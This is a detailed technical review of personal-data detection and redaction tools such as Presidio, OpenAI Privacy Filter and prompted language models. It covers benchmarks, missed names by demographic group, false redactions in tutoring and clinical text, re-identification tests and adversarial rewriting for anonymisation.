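The gap is large on the first five datasets and small on the others, whose labels are closer to Privacy Filter's categories. The researchers generated those five datasets themselves and wrote definitions for them, so an organisation with less complete definitions should expect a smaller gap. Some of the items, such as an invented "Temporal Clearance Level", are also not personal data in the usual sense. The definitions did matter, as Ministral's recall on the archive texts was 0.698 without them. Ministral's higher recall came with lower precision on the finance texts, at 0.508 compared with 0.676 for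 Privacy Filter.

### Sensitive facts and partial mentions

*REDACT*, a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, measures separately how well tools find the most sensitive data and how well they find incomplete mentions. It has 13,427 synthetic documents in 25 languages, with 324,078 labelled items of 51 types. A program planned the documents by varying nine properties, including language, subject, format, length and how close together the personal details are. It combined them so that every pair of values, such as Thai and "log entry", would occur in at least one planned document. A language model then wrote the texts.

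Each item has a sensitivity tier:

| Tier | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| High | Religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, crime, medical information, allergies, date of birth |
| Medium | Names, contact details, account and identity numbers, passwords |
| Low | City, nationality, gender, job title, employer and similar background |

Each item also has a label for its form of disclosure. A complete disclosure gives the whole identifier, such as "John Smith". A partial one gives only part of it, such as an initial and surname or the last few digits of a number. An obfuscated one hides or distorts the value. Another label records whether the text really discloses the information or only mentions it, as in a hypothetical example.

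The researchers ran five detectors on 1,000 of the documents, 40 per language. They counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the labelled text and had the right type. On the high tier, Presidio's recall was 0.07, against 0.42 for GLiNER, 0.57 for Privacy Filter, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio's recall was higher on the low tier, at 0.23, while the other four did best on the high tier.

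Presidio found 23% of complete mentions, 2% of partial ones and 7% of obfuscated ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%, though both did worse on obfuscated ones. Some obfuscated mentions are garbled by simulated scanning errors, but a reader could still make them out. Others are tags such as "[NAME]", where an earlier tool has removed the value, so missing them exposes nothing.

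The tier labels are less reliable than the others. Two people checked 510 items and agreed on the tier 90.5% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement. The boundary between tiers is therefore uncertain, and a difference of a few points between tiers would mean little.

Presidio's weakness on the high tier is too large to be explained by where the boundary falls. It has no default type for medical conditions, sexual orientation or union membership. Still, the test probably makes Presidio look worse than it would in an English-speaking office. Only 40 of the 1,000 documents were in English, and Presidio has a single type for nationality, religion and political group where the benchmark has several, so some correct finds may have counted as errors.

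The language models may do better on generated documents than they would on real text, because generated documents tend to state a religion or an illness in plain words. Much of Privacy Filter's 0.57 comes from its broad category for account numbers, and it still has difficulty with religion, for which it has no category.

### Clues before, after and missing

In OpenAI's stress test, Privacy Filter's overall recall was 0.863 when a clue came before the value, 0.705 when the clue came after it, and 0.584 when there was no clue. The table shows how much the effect varies by type of personal data.

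| Type of data | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Web or IP address | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Password or key | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Street address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

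An email address is recognisable by itself, but "442 222 47571" without context could be a phone number, a part number or a meter reading. Leaving an isolated date in the text is often correct, since nothing connects it to a person. Street addresses are more worrying, because the model missed more than half of them even when the surrounding words made clear that they were addresses.

Privacy Filter can use clues that come before or after a piece of personal data, but it may use the later ones less well because it began as a model that reads only from left to right.

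Clues such as labels matter most in tables and forms, where the label is often in a different cell from the value. A program could put the column heading in front of each value before running the language model. Presidio needs a clue less often. By default, it reports a phone number even without one, but only if the number matches a format it supports.

Misleading clues also cause misses. In 178 examples, one sentence described a value as something harmless, although the rest of the text made clear that it was personal. Recall on these examples was 0.687.

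### Unusual formatting

Personal data can arrive in an odd form without anyone trying to hide it. Speech transcripts write digits as words, copied documents break lines in the middle of an address, and people hurry. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on several such changes:

| Change | Examples | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 0.631 |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 0.674 |
| Letters given in a spelling alphabet | 115 | 0.694 |
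| Line breaks inside the value | 219 | 0.812 |
| Similar-looking characters | 247 | 0.907 |
| A symbol replaced by an emoji | 31 | 0.935 |
| Names shortened to initials or fragments | 24 | 0.958 |
| A word replaced by an emoji | 46 | 0.962 |
| Punctuation in web or email addresses written as words | 85 | 0.976 |

Several of these groups are small, and the mix of data types differs between them, so only the large differences are meaningful. The model handles changes to a few characters but does much worse when the change breaks up or respells the whole value.

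Rules also have trouble with small changes in format. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that Presidio could not detect email addresses with punctuation written out as words, while Privacy Filter handles them well. Odd spacing and missing separators reduced Presidio's recall on card numbers from 0.900 in tidy text to 0.700 in messy text.

The same test included Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. It was by far the best on text with spelling mistakes, with an F1 of 0.869 against 0.659 for Presidio. Its recall fell from 1.000 to 0.543 on card numbers and from 0.938 to 0.471 on places, mostly because it gave them the wrong type, labelling card numbers as Social Security numbers and including city names in longer street addresses. A tool that removes both types would still have masked this data. The actual leaks occurred when the model returned output that a program could not read, as it did for 14 of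 the 560 messy texts, or returned an empty list for some slangy messages that contained a name and an email address.

### Other languages and scripts

OpenAI measured Privacy Filter's recall at 0.937 to 0.969 in six western European languages on PII-Masking-300k. On synthetic text in 13 other languages, recall ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese.

The gap was wider on the short sentences with a clue before the value. Recall was 0.956 in English and between 0.715 (Turkish) and 0.821 (Korean) in the other languages. But the company also reports 0.863 for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples, and does not explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, English leads Korean by about 4 points instead of 13.

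Uppala measured much lower scores on names in encyclopaedic text, partly because of a different definition of personal data, but that does not explain why scores differ between languages. Uppala found that the differences do not come from the model splitting words in unfamiliar scripts into more pieces, which could make names harder to recognise. Farsi words split into 1.65 pieces on average, close to 1.40 for English, yet the F1 for Farsi was only 0.04. Bengali words split into 2.42 pieces, and the F1 was 0.20. The script is not decisive either, since Italian and Portuguese, which use the Latin alphabet, scored only 0.05 and 0.07. The most likely cause is the amount of training text in each language, which OpenAI has not published.

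In *REDACT*, the two large language models led and Presidio came last in all 25 languages. An organisation can load a spaCy model for another language into Presidio, but it then needs to know which language each text is in, and a message that mixes two languages suits neither language's model.

### Values explained far away in the text

People sometimes define a term early in a conversation and use it much later. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and the number appears only after a long stretch of unrelated chat. Privacy Filter's recall fell steadily as the distance between the definition and its use grew.

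One reason is the model's limited range. Each of its eight layers connects a word piece with at most 128 others on either side, so a clue can influence a value at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 word pieces away. A distant clue has to pass through several layers. OpenAI suggests a second reason, that the training data contained few examples of this kind.

Presidio looks for context words only near a match, so the distant definition does not help it either. It could find the number only if the format matched one of its patterns. A prompted model that receives the whole conversation can use the definition. If a program splits a long document into chunks, the model loses that advantage unless the program passes on what the earlier chunks contained. Walia and colleagues designed bc2 to keep a list of the people it has already redacted and add it to each later prompt.

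### Which misses an engineer can foresee

When a pattern misses something, an engineer can find the reason by reading the pattern. Presidio's phone rules, for example, reject certain extensions, and Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest adding a pattern for them. The tool would then catch every number in that form and still match everything it matched before, although the new pattern may cause false alarms.

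A trained model doesn't come with a list of what it will miss. Pham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconsistent on at least 10% of the names in each rare group, recognising a name in one text but missing it in a nearly identical one. A model that masks a name in one test may therefore miss it in another text.

Models can also improve, but Zafar and Nowaczyk warn that retraining a model on its failures can make it fail on text that it used to handle. They recommend rerunning all the old cases as well as the new ones. Changing a prompt is quicker than retraining. Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on real reports and found that it often overlooked abbreviations for race and gender, and passages in other languages. They used these errors to revise the prompts, and the share of narratives with any missed item fell from 30.0% to 6.7%.

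Being able to predict what a tool will miss has limited value for the data that matters most. Presidio finds names with a trained model, so the names it misses are as hard to predict as those any other model misses. Users can know in advance that no pattern covers the word "epilepsy", but the word still stays in the message.

### Whose names the tools miss

Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested whether PII tools miss some groups' names more often than others in *Behind the Mask*. They inserted first names into 32 sentences from real customer-service conversations and ran three tools: Amazon's and Google's commercial services, and Presidio with a larger name-recognition model than its default. They counted a name as associated with a group if more than 75% of the people with that name in American mortgage records reported belonging to it. The table gives the share of mentions that each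 tool missed. The names within each set were about equally common, so rarity should not explain the differences.

| Names associated with | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Set 1:** Black people | 20.0% | 18.1% | 29.5% |
| Hispanic people | 28.4% | 12.4% | 24.7% |
| White people | 21.3% | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| **Set 2:** Asian people and Pacific Islanders | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
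| White people | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |

Google's service missed Asian and Pacific Islander names almost three times as often as white ones. Presidio's gap in that set was small and not statistically significant, but it missed names associated with Black people about one and a half times as often as white ones. That figure is rough because the first set has only 20 names associated with Black people. In a separate set of New York baby names, where the researchers did not control for rarity, Google's service missed 56.3% of the names associated with Black children and 29.2% of those associated with white children.

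The wording around the name mattered even more than the group. Depending on the sentence, the tools missed between 6% and 100% of the names. Full names were much easier to detect, and Presidio missed only 8.1% of the names of members of the US Congress. The people most at risk are therefore those mentioned only by first name, like Jack in Ines Halvorsen's message, and whose names were rare in the model's training data.

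*In the Name of Fairness* (2023) found systematic differences between demographic groups in medical records too, and recommends fine-tuning to reduce them. All these figures predate the current tools. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, but its model card gives no miss rates by group. An organisation can measure the differences by inserting names common among its customers and staff into sentences from its own documents and comparing the miss rates.

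## Harmless text that each method removes

A tool can catch most personal data by marking everything that might be personal, but it then removes words that the reader needs. Most text contains little personal data, so even a tool that rarely marks harmless words can mark more of them than personal ones.

### Why false alarms outnumber correct finds

Suppose a company's messages contain 100,000 words, of which 2,000 are personal. A tool finds 95% of the personal words and wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones. It makes 1,900 correct marks (95% of 2,000) and 1,960 wrong ones (2% of 98,000), so its precision is 1,900 / 3,860, or 49%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it could make only about 211 wrong marks, or about 0.2% of the harmless words.

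The same tool looks better on text that contains more personal data. In the Russian benchmark published with *GLiNER Guard*, personal data makes up 19.6% of the characters. Real text usually has much less. McMurry, Fitch and colleagues (2013) counted about one personal word for every 15 others in hospital discharge summaries (*Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling*). Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) found that 3.65% of the words in Oxford hospital records were personal (*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*). In the tutoring sessions that Zhou and colleagues studied, the share was about 0.26%, counting each labelled item as one word. The table applies the error rates from the example to each of these texts.

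| Text | Personal share | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian benchmark | 19.6% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Discharge summaries | 6.25% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Oxford hospital records | 3.65% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Company messages in the example | 2% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics tutoring | 0.26% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Precision does not measure how much of the text remains. In all five rows the tool removes 2% of the harmless words. Readers may not notice the missing words if they are scattered at random, but will notice if they are the names of machines.

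### Words read as names

In the CVs that Yashwant and colleagues redacted, spaCy tagged section headings and the "jack" in "pallet jack" as people. It sometimes extended a name into the address on the next line.

Some false positives are names that don't refer to a real person. In the tutoring sessions, Presidio marked the names of characters in word problems, such as "Alex" in "If Alex has 5 apples", though removing them does little harm to the lesson.

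EqualifyEverything, a document tool for course materials at the University of Illinois Chicago, no longer uses Presidio to detect names, places and dates. Its developers explain in a comment in the detection code, *pii_analyzer.py*, that they removed that detection because it flagged so many technical terms, companies and job titles as personal data. The tool now looks only for email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers, bank account numbers, Social Security numbers and driving licences.

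This protects the teaching text but also leaves a student's name in the same file. By default, the tool also drops any finding that scores below 0.85. The phone number in Microsoft's 2019 log reached that score only because the word "phone" was nearby, so with similar scores the tool would miss a number without such a word next to it.

### Numbers read as identifiers

Mathematics lessons contain many numbers that look like dates or identity numbers. Zhou and colleagues received 1,000 tutoring sessions (115,620 messages) that a US platform had already redacted with Presidio and its own rules. The platform could not share the originals, so the researchers had to infer what each redaction removed.

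A language model received each message with at least three messages before and after it. The model judged whether the missing text had been personal and, if so, wrote a plausible replacement. Three researchers checked its answers on 100 sessions and revised the prompt until the model corrected at least 95% of the errors they had found, then ran it on all 1,000 sessions.

Of the 4,648 messages with redactions, 3,015 (65%) lost harmless text. More than 99% of the redactions labelled as driving licence numbers were mistakes, as were 97% of those labelled as course numbers and 93% of those labelled as phone numbers. One student probably wrote "9351 / 7 = 1335.8571", and the platform's tool removed the digits after 1335.

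To check that mathematics was causing the false redactions, the researchers split the sessions into mathematical and conversational stretches. A program identified the mathematical stretches by scoring each message for its density of mathematical terms and expressions, then adding neighbouring messages with a similar meaning. These stretches held 36.6% of the messages and contained 2,539 false redactions and 520 true ones, compared with 929 false and 1,455 true in the conversational stretches. By those counts, 73% of the false redactions were in the mathematical stretches, although the paper's summary gives 55.5%. The researchers chose the cut-offs that best separated false redactions from true ones, which exaggerates the contrast, but the pattern held at every cut-off they tried.

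They then restored the harmless text, replaced the real personal data with invented values, and tested Presidio and six language models on the result. The table shows Presidio and the best model from each of three companies. A "basic" prompt only lists the types of personal data to find.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 0.254 | 0.747 | 0.379 |
| GPT-5.2, basic prompt | 0.759 | 0.707 | 0.732 |
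| Claude 4.5 Opus, basic prompt | 0.911 | 0.730 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic prompt | 0.887 | 0.760 | 0.818 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompt warns about mathematics | 0.869 | 0.735 | 0.796 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompt also labels mathematical messages | 0.888 | 0.764 | 0.821 |

Nearly all the gain came from replacing Presidio with a capable language model. The basic prompt raised F1 from 0.379 to 0.818, and the more elaborate prompts changed Gemini's score by less than the margin of error. Zhou and colleagues instead credit the improvement to prompts that mention mathematics.

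Much of Presidio's low score also comes from its settings. It wrongly reported 3,386 dates and 344 driving licences, while Gemini with the most detailed prompt wrongly reported 16 dates and no licences. The sessions contain only a few real dates and two real licence numbers. Based on the paper's counts, switching off those two types would have raised Presidio's precision to about 0.70 and its F1 to about 0.72, with almost no loss of recall.

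Gemini's advantage also came with a drawback in the mathematical passages, where it found 62% of the personal data and Presidio found 72%. The comparison probably favours the language models as well, because a language model helped write the answer key and generated the replacement names.

### Public people, companies and places

Real names, phone numbers and addresses are not always private. Presidio's precision on ChatGPT prompts was 0.16, partly because it flagged public figures such as Taylor Swift. Language models make similar mistakes with companies.

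*The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of links that companies send by text message, used a language model to search the linked pages and the data files behind them. Two reviewers then checked everything the model flagged.

| Searched | Items | Flagged | Confirmed as personal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pages | 87,080 | 1,916 | 553 |
| Data files | 14,104 | 1,958 | 148 |

The model wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the pages, but 71% of its page flags were wrong because few pages contained personal data. On the data files, 92% of its flags were wrong. Most of those flags marked public information, such as company contact details, despite an explicit instruction in the prompt to ignore it.

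Whether a place or an age counts as harmless depends on the policy. One English medical benchmark leaves ages below 90 unlabelled, as US health privacy rules allow. The new model in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) appeared to remove 6.21% of the harmless text in that benchmark. The figure fell to 0.89% when the researchers stopped counting the removal of those ages as errors.

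### Clinical records: the Oxford study

Medical notes contain many words that look like names, such as fractures named after the people who first described them. Kuo and colleagues tested nine tools on 3,650 records from Oxford's public hospitals, written between January 2020 and January 2022. The sample had 1,000 general radiology reports, 1,000 tissue reports, and 1,650 scan requests and reports from a specialist database of arm and hand conditions. Two clinicians labelled every record and settled their disagreements, all of which arose because one of them had overlooked a word.

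The researchers ran the tools between April and June 2024. Four were built for medical records, and five were general language models, which received zero, one, five or ten examples in the prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision, the recall and the 3.65% share of personal words.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless words removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
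| One clinician, scored against another | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.977 | 0.1% |
| Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.3% |
| AnonCAT, fine-tuned on 365 records | 0.978 | 0.850 | 0.910 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 0.874 | 0.924 | 0.898 | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5, ten examples | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.831 | 0.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, ten examples | 0.297 | 0.904 | 0.448 | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, five examples | 0.077 | 0.990 | 0.198 | 30–45% |

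The range for Llama 3 comes from an inconsistency in the paper, which reports an F1 of 0.198 although its precision and recall for that model give 0.14. Either way, the model found nearly all the personal data by removing a large part of each record, including diagnoses and symptoms.

The smallest models also added text. Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini inserted explanations of the task and long runs of punctuation when given five examples or fewer. Gemma 7B invented a past injury, gave treatment advice and translated records into other languages. Its F1 with ten examples was 0.041. The researchers saw no invented text from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, though they read only 50 outputs for each setting.

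GPT-4 was less consistent across report types than its overall score suggests. Its F1 was 0.949 on tissue reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on X-ray reports of arms and hands, which are free text. The Azure service's F1 varied less. Microsoft supplied the service free and paid the study's computing costs, but took no part in the design or analysis.

### Newer language models on clinical notes

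Later tests show the same weakness in larger and newer models, mostly for particular kinds of text. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 4 Maverick on 1,381 varied notes from Stanford's hospitals. The two Gemini models found 90% of the personal data, averaged across nine types. But the four models' precision on hospital names was only 0.50 to 0.68, so about a third to a half of what they marked as hospital names was wrong. They may have treated general mentions of a clinic or ward as the name of a hospital.

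Hellemans and colleagues measured how much harmless text each tool removed from real Dutch notes, 300 from a hospital and 100 from a general practice. The table shows the share of identifying characters each tool found and the share of harmless characters it removed.

| Tool | Found, hospital | Found, general practice | Harmless text removed, hospital | Harmless text removed, general practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
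| Two physicians | 98.5–98.8% | not tested | 0.17–0.36% | not tested |
| Small model trained on the hospital's notes | 98.9% | 87.0% | 0.24% | 0.29% |
| Belgian DEDUCE (rules) | 88.0% | 74.9% | 0.63% | 0.90% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 84.2% | 60.8% | 0.88% | 0.31% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 72.1% | 66.9% | 0.61% | 11.46% |

Privacy Filter removed almost nineteen times as much harmless text from the general practice notes as from the hospital notes, so a test on one kind of document may not predict how much harmless text a tool will remove from another. Every tool's output also went through a program that joins and extends marked spans, which may account for some of the 11.46%.

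These figures give all harmless text equal weight. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, asked a physician and a computer scientist to judge 500 wrongly removed words from each of several tools. On 204 referral letters to rheumatologists, 18% of the words that Llama 3.3 wrongly removed were clinically relevant, compared with 3% for a combination of Presidio and ClinicalBERT, a model trained on medical text.

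Llama 3.3 still did less damage in total, because it wrongly removed 2,404 words while the combination wrongly removed 29,609. If the samples are representative, about 430 of the words Llama 3.3 wrongly removed were clinically relevant, compared with about 830 for the combination. On 2,000 American discharge summaries, however, ClinicalBERT alone lost far less clinical information than Llama 3.3. ClinicalBERT had an advantage there because its developers had trained it on the same collection of notes. For every tool, physicians rated most of the clinically relevant losses as serious.

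None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may remove less.

### Setting a limit on false alarms

F1 depends on both a tool's error rates and the share of personal data in the test. The tool in the worked example has an F1 of 0.94 on the Russian benchmark and 0.20 on the tutoring sessions, although its error rates are the same on both. An organisation can therefore learn little from a tool's benchmark F1 about how often the tool will be wrong on the organisation's own text.

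A fixed limit on false alarms avoids this problem. Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold on 100,000 real chats. They compared the detectors at a limit of 0.1%, then repeated the comparison at 0.25% and 0.5%, which allow 250 and 500 wrong flags per type. The table gives recall at all three limits on AI4Privacy text with Cisco's corrected labels.

| Type | Detector | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
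| Phone number | Cisco | 0.904 | 0.956 | 0.991 |
| Phone number | Fastino GLiNER2 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| Phone number | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.967 |
| Card number | Cisco | 0.976 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Card number | Fastino GLiNER2 | 0.568 | 0.706 | 0.815 |
| Card number | Nvidia GLiNER | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.707 |

On phone numbers, Privacy Filter is the best of the three at the strictest false-alarm limit and the worst at the loosest. An F1 score at one threshold would not show this change. On card numbers, allowing five times as many false alarms barely improves Nvidia's detector but improves Fastino's by 25 percentage points.

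An organisation that handles a million chats a day and sets the limit at 0.25% should expect up to 2,500 wrong flags a day for each type of data, assuming its chats resemble those in the test.

Someone still has to decide which flags are wrong, and Hsu and Berlin relied on labels made with Cisco's own definitions. They also tried counting every flag as a false alarm, which needs no labels. That fails at the 0.1% limit because 0.41% of the conversations contain real phone numbers, which even a perfect detector would flag. Because the method counts conversations rather than words, a redaction tool that removes one harmless number from a chat also scores the same as one that removes fifty. For redaction, limiting the share of harmless text removed would be better.

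### Ways to keep harmless text

The easiest remedy is to turn off the data types that cause the false alarms, as the Chicago developers did. Aghakasiri and colleagues limited Presidio to selected types, such as names and phone numbers. On the discharge summaries, precision rose from 0.34 to 0.83 while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.75. On the referral letters, precision rose only from 0.17 to 0.27 and recall fell from 0.76 to 0.69, so many of the false alarms there came from types that the researchers needed to keep on.

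A stop-list is more selective. Yashwant and colleagues ignored any detected name that contained a listed word, and all 600 work-related terms they wanted to keep survived. They had seen the errors before writing the list, and every CV followed the same layout, so the perfect score is weak evidence that a stop-list would work as well on other documents. Like a loosely matched allow-list, the rule can leak real names, such as Jack, a colleague of Ines Halvorsen. Each project needs its own list, and someone should check it against the names of staff and customers.

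McMurry and colleagues tried something close to an automatic stop-list. They counted how often each word appeared in 10,000 medical journal articles, which do not name patients, and checked whether the word was in any of ten medical dictionaries. A classifier combined this with other clues, such as whether the word was a noun. It found 98% of the personal words, but its precision was 62%, which implies that it removed about 4% of the harmless words. The researchers deliberately favoured recall. They also trained the classifier on equal numbers of personal and harmless words, which probably made it overestimate how often words are personal.

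Context rules work better for numbers than for names. The CV patterns remove a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so they keep employment years but miss a date of birth introduced in other words, such as "born on". They remove a ZIP code only after a state abbreviation. Hsu and Berlin's definitions apply the same idea to card numbers, excluding the number in "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" even though it passes the Luhn test.

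Prompts that state what to keep do not always work. The model in *The Tragedy of Convenience* flagged company contact details despite its instructions, and the warning about mathematics did not help Gemini. Examples helped more, at least for an older model. In the Oxford study, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 0.530 with no examples to 0.831 with ten, almost entirely because it removed less harmless text.

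Fine-tuned models removed the least harmless text. The model that Hellemans and colleagues trained on 4,470 annotated hospital notes removed about as much as the physicians did. Of the 1,236 harmless characters it removed, 883 were at the edges of real personal data, where it had marked slightly too much. But fine-tuning can also make a model miss more personal data. The same model found 98.9% of the identifying text in hospital notes and 87.0% in general practice notes. After the Oxford researchers expanded AnonCAT's categories and tuned it, its precision reached 0.978, but its recall on names fell from 0.981 to 0.785.

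## Rewriting text to remove indirect clues

Removing every name and number from Ines Halvorsen's message leaves its last sentence, "I am the only night trainer with epilepsy", so her colleagues can still tell who wrote it. Neither Presidio nor Privacy Filter has a category for this kind of clue.

One baseline in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) is a rule-based program that replaces gendered words with neutral ones and job titles with the name of a sector. It edits every match, no matter whom the words describe, and it presumably has no rule for the phrase "the only". *SurrogateShield* has a detector for risky combinations of details, modeled on the well-known combination of ZIP code, date of birth and gender.

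The repair crew would lose no useful information if Ines's last sentence were deleted. In other texts, the reader needs the detail that could identify the person. For example, an interview about someone's research is of little use without the research. The main argument for rewriting with a language model is that it can make such a detail vaguer and keep the rest of its meaning.

### Naming people from masked text

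An attacker can try to guess a fact about the writer, such as age or occupation (attribute inference), or identify the writer (re-identification). In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested re-identification on 822 invented interviews about work, each drawing on public information about a real person who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked language models to name the interviewee. Most of the models could run up to ten web searches. The best five set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

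The researchers then edited 143 interviews that at least one attacker had solved, and ran 12 set-ups on the results.

| Edit | Characters changed | Identified, average attacker | Identified, best attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| False details replace true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
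| A model trained on past attacks picks the spans to mask | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |

Presidio made little difference because ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a time span, revealed who people were. False details worked better, but several attackers dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. False details can also harm other people by wrongly identifying them.

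These percentages describe people who are easy to find. All of them had publicised themselves, and an attacker had already identified the interviewees in the 143 interviews. Wen and Li searched 1,250 real interviews published by Anthropic and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true figure may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were.

Ford and colleagues argue that an intruder can only use unusual details to identify patients one at a time. Language models also process one text at a time, but the five best set-ups took between 41 and 258 seconds per interview on average. An attacker can also use the models' confidence ratings to choose which answers to trust. For six set-ups, between 89% and 97% of the names the models gave with high confidence were correct.

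### Adversarial rewriting

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Reddit user who found "this left shark thing" hilarious and had walked over to see it live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the "left shark" was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the user probably lived there.

Their method uses a language model's ability to make such guesses to decide what to rewrite:

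1. The user chooses which attributes to protect.
2. A guessing model reads the text, infers what it can about each attribute and explains its reasoning.
3. A rewriting model receives the text and the guesses, and removes or generalises the passages that led to them.
4. The guessing model reads the new version, without seeing the earlier ones, and guesses again.
5. The loop stops when the guessing model can infer none of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

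Suppose the company protects health information and anything that singles out one employee. In the first round, the guessing model might flag the epilepsy and the words "the only night trainer", and the rewriting model might produce "I am a night trainer with a health condition". In the second round, the guessing model might flag "night trainer" because a depot has few of them, and the rewriting model might change the sentence to "I work at the depot". If the third round produces no guesses, the loop stops.

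The choice of protected attributes affects what the loop removes. Staab and colleagues protected age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. With that list, the loop would target "Memphis" and perhaps "pallet jack", which the crew needs, but not "epilepsy".

They tested the method on comments from 426 Reddit users whose attributes human readers had labelled, and used GPT-4 as the final attacker. They scored the attacker's guesses instead of span recall, which can mislead. For example, a tool that removes "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released" but leaves "Now I am 25" has a recall of one half but hides nothing about the writer's age.

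| Text | Attributes guessed correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 86.7% |
| Masked by Microsoft's Azure service | 66.3% |
| Three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 | 45.3% |
| Five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 | 41.6% |

When GPT-4 rewrote the text five times without the guesses, the attacker's accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than with them. In a study, 50 participants rated the rewritten texts 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, and the Azure texts 0.38 and 0.47.

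Broad facts were harder to hide than precise ones. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. Some correct guesses came from stereotypes. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, a model may guess that the writer is a woman even after every direct reference to sex is removed. Only removing the topic would prevent that guess.

### RedacBench: how much meaning rewriting costs

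*RedacBench*, by Jeon and colleagues, measures how much sensitive information rewriting removes and how much other information is lost. Its 514 texts are 36 student essays, 342 emails from the energy company Enron and 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. A language model split each text into propositions, the smallest facts that a reader could infer from it. For example, one proposition from an email about financing a building is that the project has 134 apartments. The model also drafted 187 security policies and marked which propositions broke which policy. Two annotators corrected the results, leaving 8,053 propositions.

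After redaction, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether a reader could still infer each proposition. The two scores are:

- Security = sensitive propositions removed / all sensitive propositions
- Utility = other propositions kept / all other propositions

The researchers tested masking and an adapted form of adversarial rewriting, in which a model lists the passages that break the policy and then generalises them. The table gives security scores, then utility scores, for five of the 11 models after masking and after one or two rounds of rewriting.

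| Model | Security, masking | Security, one round | Security, two rounds | Utility, masking | Utility, one round | Utility, two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8% | 63.4% | 80.9% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 80.2% | 48.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4% | 68.2% | 77.0% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
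| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 72.8% | 59.1% | 44.4% |

Masking removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive propositions and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones across the 11 models. Two rounds with GPT-5-mini removed the largest share of sensitive propositions, along with more than three-fifths of the harmless ones.

The masking scores are weak evidence about Presidio, because language models did the masking and were given the policy. The models also rewrote text, as when GPT-4.1-mini changed "Randy Gay's personal leave" to "another employee's personal leave" in a published sample. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using a language model.

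Some of the loss of harmless content is avoidable. The researchers redacted the texts by hand in three versions. The mildest removed 62.8% of the sensitive propositions and kept 85.2% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4 removed slightly fewer sensitive propositions in one round and kept only 68.6% of the harmless ones. But even the researchers, who knew the benchmark well, kept only 57.5% of the harmless propositions when they removed 72.6% of the sensitive ones. In many of these texts, the same words convey both sensitive and harmless facts.

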